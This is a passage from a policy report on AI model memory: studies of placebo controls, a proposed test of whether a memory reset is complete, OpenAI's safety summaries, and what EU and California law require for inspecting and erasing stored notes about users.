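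*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger experiment that found a much weaker effect. In it, 762 US adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that picked posts at random, and others had either no slider or a button that only swapped the first two threads.

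In the original study, a fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. In the new one, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. Only 28 percent of the people with the fake slider used it. Those who did were slightly more likely to feel in control, at an estimated 12 percent compared with 8 percent.

The original feed showed only ten posts at a time, so Hsu and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the slider because it let them see more posts, which would be a real benefit. The 2018 study doesn't show that every delete button will satisfy users. But both experiments used settings with an immediate, visible effect. As Hsu and colleagues point out, a setting that deletes personal data may never give any feedback, so users have even less to judge it by.

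False confidence in a control could also lead people to reveal more. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with finer control over sharing information chose to share more. If Anna believes she can erase anything with one click, she may tell the assistant things she would otherwise have kept to herself.

### How to test a full reset

A reset is full if nobody can afterward tell the assistant's replies from those a new account would get. Researchers could test this without access to the company's systems.

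They would open 20 pairs of accounts with the same plan, language and location. For a few weeks, they would chat in one account of each pair as an invented person who wants to open a café, has a nut allergy and is worried about a sister, while leaving the other account unused. They would then reset the account they had used and ask both accounts the same questions in new chats. The questions could include "Should I leave my job to start a business?" or "What should I cook for six people?"

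A judge who knows about the invented person would read each pair of replies and guess which came from the reset account. If none of the old memory remains, the judge should be right about half the time. These results, from 400 pairs of replies at each stage, are invented.

| When the researchers ask | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Before the reset | 312 of 400 (78%) |
| After deleting the notes and turning memory off | 206 of 400 (52%) |
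| After turning memory on again, with the old chats still there | 284 of 400 (71%) |
| After also deleting the chats and files, with memory on | 197 of 400 (49%) |

Guessing would usually produce between 180 and 220 correct answers, so the assistant passes while memory is off, fails once it can read the old chats again, and passes when those chats are gone. A company that tested only the second stage would miss the problem. The first stage is necessary because if a judge can't recognize the old account before the reset, failing to recognize it afterward doesn't show that the reset worked.

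Passing the test doesn't prove that every trace of the old notes is gone. If they still clearly affected one reply in 50, the judge would be right about 51 percent of the time, and the researchers would need roughly 20,000 pairs to have a good chance of noticing. Traces would be easier to detect if the researchers concentrated on questions for which the invented facts matter. They should also repeat the test after a month, since OpenAI warns that deletions and memory updates take time to spread through its systems.

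The test covers only what affects replies. An assistant would have passed it in the summer of 2025 even though OpenAI was storing deleted chats for the court. To check whether a company still has a copy, an auditor would have to examine its databases, backups and logs.

A full reset doesn't cover training, for a similar reason. If OpenAI has used Anna's chats to train a model, deleting her notes doesn't change the model's weights. But a new account uses the same weights, so any effect of that training appears in both sets of replies, and the judge can't use it to tell them apart. Removing that effect would mean changing the model for everyone.

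### Should anything survive the off switch?

Turning memory off, or choosing an unpersonalized temporary chat, doesn't stop ChatGPT from using what OpenAI calls safety summaries. OpenAI announced these in May 2026 in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A model trained for the purpose writes these short notes when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence against others. ChatGPT may use them in a later chat if there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI says the notes are separate from ordinary memory and that it keeps them for a limited time.

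There is a good argument for keeping safety warnings after a user turns memory off. Suppose a man writes on Monday that he wants to hurt his former girlfriend, and on Thursday asks in a new chat how to find out when a hospital's night shift ends. The second question is harmless by itself. If turning memory off also removed the warning from Monday, people who intend harm could easily avoid detection.

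OpenAI's own tests partly support the argument. In difficult cases spread over several conversations, the rate of safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52 percent for harm to others and by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm. But OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so we can't tell how often the model still responded badly. A 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

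The summaries can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a novelist asks for help with a murder plot, the summary might wrongly describe her as planning a murder. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for her to read or correct it.

Fraud seems to justify a different exception. Someone who uses an assistant to write scam messages shouldn't be able to destroy the evidence by deleting the chats, so a company has a reason to keep some records for investigators. But investigators can use those records without the model seeing them. A suicide warning helps only if the model can use it in its replies, though perhaps only for a short time. A company that applies a single "safety" exception to both could store more than it needs to and let the model use more than it should.

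Exceptions also tend to grow. OpenAI has said it may explore similar methods for other high-risk areas, such as biology and cybersecurity. That may be sensible, but each addition would further limit what turning memory off does, and users who turned it off under the old rules may never hear about the new ones.

OpenAI mentions the safety exception in its help pages, but it would be better placed next to the off switch, where people make the decision. Users should be told which risks it covers, whether the information can affect replies or is only for investigators, the longest the company may keep it, and how to dispute a mistake. OpenAI gives a 30-day limit for its logs of deleted memories, so "a limited time" is unnecessarily vague for the safety notes.

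Someone who is thinking about suicide might stop confiding in the assistant if she learns that it can carry a warning into later chats even when memory is off. But people who discover this exception by accident may stop trusting the off switch altogether, as some did when they learned about the court order. The company can explain the rule without revealing exactly which phrases trigger it.

Outsiders could check whether the exception is as narrow as the company claims. They could mention ordinary sadness after a breakup in one of two test accounts, turn memory off in both, and compare the advice each gives about jobs, money and travel. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without safety summaries. That is reassuring, but people can like two replies equally even if one discourages a risky plan because of a note the user can't see.

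## What does the law already require?

Companies designed the controls for deleting notes and turning memory off. In the EU and California, users also have legal rights over what an assistant stores, regardless of the controls a product offers.

None of the main laws mentions assistant memory, so courts and regulators have to treat it as something more familiar, such as personal data, a search result or a promise to customers.

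| Rule | Disclosure | Inspection | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | In general terms | Yes, of stored data | Yes, with exceptions |
| EU Digital Services Act | In general terms, for recommender systems | Mainly for researchers | Perhaps a search option without profiling, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Only that the user is dealing with an AI | No | No |
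| California Consumer Privacy Act | In general terms | Yes, including inferences | Partly |
| California's automated-decision rules | Only for important decisions, from January 2027 | Same | An opt-out from such decisions |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Only that the chatbot is an AI | No | No |
| US ban on deceptive practices | If a claim or an omission misleads people | No | If a company breaks its promise to delete |

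### The EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. A note in Anna's account that repeats something she said clearly qualifies, and a note that records something the system inferred about her very probably does too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments count as well as facts.

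In 2014 the same court had decided that the legal analysis in a file on someone's residence permit was not itself personal data. A company could therefore try to argue that an inference is only analysis, although a note that Anna "tends to be impulsive with money" describes her rather than the law.

In 2022 the court also applied the stricter rules for sensitive data to the name of a person's partner, because someone could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, a note that a user parks at a cancer clinic every Tuesday could be health data, and a company would usually need her explicit consent to keep it.

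The GDPR's information duties require only general disclosure. A company has to tell people why it collects their data, on what legal ground, how long it will keep the data, and what rights they have. A privacy notice can cover all this when someone opens an account. These duties don't clearly require a message when the system writes a note about the user or later uses it.

The right of access goes much further. Anna can ask for a copy of her data, including data that a memory summary doesn't show. Dash and colleagues' participants got their notes this way. Unless an exception applies, the right should also cover OpenAI's safety summaries. If one of these described a novelist as planning a murder, the novelist could ask to see it and to have it corrected.

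Users can also ask a company to erase data, for example if it no longer needs the data or if they withdraw the consent it relied on. The right to object to profiling depends on the company's legal ground for it. If the company relies on its "legitimate interests", it must stop when Anna objects unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh hers. If it relies on her consent, she can withdraw it instead. If it relies on its contract with her, she has no general right to object, though she can dispute whether the contract requires a profile.

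*Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) for organizations that use AI agents, says that an agent's memory holds personal data and must be designed so that people can exercise their rights over that data. The guidance also distinguishes turning off stored memory from telling the system to ignore what it has stored.

### Does the Digital Services Act cover assistants?

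The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks and search engines. Article 27 requires platforms to explain, in their terms and conditions, the main criteria their recommender systems use. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, so they don't bind it yet. The announcement doesn't cover Claude or the Gemini app, although Google Search has had the same designation since 2023.

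It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the duties will cover. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web to answer users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there, and that an ordinary chat may not search the web. They think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

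It is also unclear whether Article 38 applies to ChatGPT, because the DSA defines a recommender system as something an online platform uses, and ChatGPT is designated as a search engine. If it does apply, using Anna's profile to word her web searches looks a lot like profiling, and OpenAI would have to offer search without it. OpenAI could reply that unpersonalized temporary chats already provide that. Anna would then have a legal right to search without memory, but still no right to know which of her ordinary answers had used it.

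Researchers may gain more than users do. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study risks to society, such as effects on mental well-being. If regulators interpret this broadly, these researchers might be able to study hidden notes they can't see now.

### What Article 50 of the AI Act adds

Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. This is meant to help users decide how far to trust the replies, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The duty covers only this disclosure, and the guidelines on it don't mention memory.

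This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, delayed other parts of the Act. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, and gave companies until December 2, 2026 to start marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market. That deadline has passed, so all of Article 50's transparency duties now apply.

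One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, such as financial advice or conversations with AI companions. Anna might therefore see several of these notices while asking about her café without learning that the assistant has a note about her hopes.

Article 50 also requires organizations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. But the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as someone's face or voice. The definition doesn't cover an assistant that uses what a user types to infer that she is lonely.

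EU consumer law may be more useful. It forbids companies from misleading people about a product's main characteristics, including by omission, and the guidelines confirm that it applies alongside Article 50. A consumer authority could argue that persistent memory is one of those characteristics.

### California and the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, a user's rights depend largely on where they live. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to profile someone's preferences, characteristics or attitudes. California's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that people can ask to see inferences that a business made itself, though the business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as the method behind an inference.

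California's rules on automated decisions add notices, an opt-out and a right to an explanation. Businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or nearly replaces human judgment in important decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. They would apply if a lender let software reject Anna's loan application, but not if an assistant encouraged her to open a café, because she would make that decision herself.

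California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It defines such chatbots partly by their ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", which usually requires memory, but it doesn't require operators to disclose what a chatbot remembers. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that it is an AI. They must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity are exempt. People use ChatGPT for company as well as for work, so the law may well cover it.

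The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. It has used this power against companies that didn't delete data as promised. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had kept the pictures of people who had deactivated their accounts. The company had to delete the pictures and the face recognition models it had built with them. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings and undermined parents' requests to delete them.

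If an assistant kept using its notes after a user pressed "delete", the FTC could bring a similar case. But this kind of law gives companies a reason to promise little. OpenAI warns that its source labels may be incomplete, so a missing source doesn't break its promise. An omission can also be deceptive if it misleads reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. The FTC could argue that failing to disclose the notes used for financial advice meets that test, but it doesn't seem to have brought such a case about assistant memory.

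### Anna asks for a note about herself

Suppose the assistant has inferred from Anna's chats about her credit card that she "tends to be impulsive with money", and has saved this as a note. She asks the company for a copy of the note, then asks it to correct the note, and finally to erase it.

| Request | If she lives in the EU | If she lives in California | If her state has no privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
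| Copy | Yes, normally within a month | Yes, normally within 45 days | Whatever the company offers |
| Correction | Yes, if the note is inaccurate | Yes, if the note is inaccurate | Whatever the company offers |
| Erasure | Usually, depending on the company's legal ground | Uncertain for the inference, but yes for the chats behind it, with exceptions | Whatever the company offers, though the FTC can act on broken promises |

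Getting a copy of the stored data is the easiest part. Correcting an inference that someone is impulsive is harder, because it isn't clear what would disprove it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) gives an example of a mistake that is easy to disprove. A user who is allergic to gluten asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend, and the system concludes that her allergy is gone.

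The company might reply to Anna that the note accurately records what the system concluded. In the exam case, the Court of Justice said that accuracy depends on what the data are for. A candidate can't correct a wrong answer afterward, because it accurately records what they knew that day. Anna's best response is that the assistant uses the note as a fact about her when it writes advice, not as a record of its own guesses.

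If she lives in the EU, she can also demand that the company stop most uses of the note while it checks the note's accuracy. If the note is incomplete, she can have a statement added, for example that she overspent one month because of a dental bill.

The two laws differ on erasure. In California, the right to delete covers information that a business collected "from the consumer". Anna wrote the chats, but the system produced the inference, so the company could argue that it doesn't have to delete the inference. She may do better by asking for a correction, since California's rules sometimes let a business delete a disputed item instead of correcting it. Both laws also have exceptions for certain legal needs, like those behind the 2025 order to keep deleted chats.

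### The right that is missing

Even if Anna gets everything she asked for, she still won't know whether the note was why the assistant advised her against a loan last month. Her rights apply to what the company stores, and none clearly entitles her to know whether a stored note shaped a particular reply.

The GDPR may come closer to this than it first appears. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that an employee of a Finnish bank, who was also a customer, could find out when and why other staff had looked at his data. If an assistant's software logs which notes it gives the model for each reply, Anna could argue that she is entitled to the same information. The AEPD accepts that an access request may cover users' prompts. Organizations must also be able to trace other intermediate material that contains personal data, according to a summary of the guidance in apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent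 = 1 new data output*.

But the GDPR doesn't clearly require companies to keep such a log for every reply, and a log alone wouldn't show whether the note changed the answer. Anna would also have to suspect that the note had influenced the answer before she would ask for the log, and she might wait a month to get it.

The GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The AEPD lists a significant effect on someone's behavior or choices as one sign of such a decision. An assistant's advice could have that effect, but a court would probably still see the café as Anna's decision.

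### Is a new law necessary?

The best argument for a new rule is that access and correction may come too late. They help only someone who already suspects that a note is wrong or influential, and Anna may have signed a lease by the time she finds out. The EU has already accepted, in Article 50, that people need some information during an interaction to judge how far to trust it. Telling ChatGPT users that it had used a note about their hopes would be much more likely to change what they do than telling them it is an AI, which most already know.

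People who think existing law is enough can point to the GDPR's general principle that companies must handle data fairly and transparently. Regulators could interpret this to require memory notices without waiting years for legislation. The products also change so quickly that a detailed rule could be out of date before it applied. ChatGPT and Claude both got new forms of memory within about two months in 2026. Users who see too many notices might start to ignore them, which the European Commission calls "banner blindness". A duty to log every use of memory would also make companies keep more data about people.

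In the EU, existing rights seem broad enough to let users inspect and reset an assistant's memory, if regulators enforce them. The argument that existing law also requires telling users when memory shaped a reply is weaker, because it relies on an interpretation that regulators don't seem to have adopted. They could start with guidance that fairness requires such a notice when an assistant uses personal notes to give advice on money or health. If a company successfully challenged the guidance in court, legislators would know they needed a new law.

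The case for legislation is stronger in the United States. The FTC can punish a company for misleading Anna, but in a state without a privacy law she may not even have a right to see the note.
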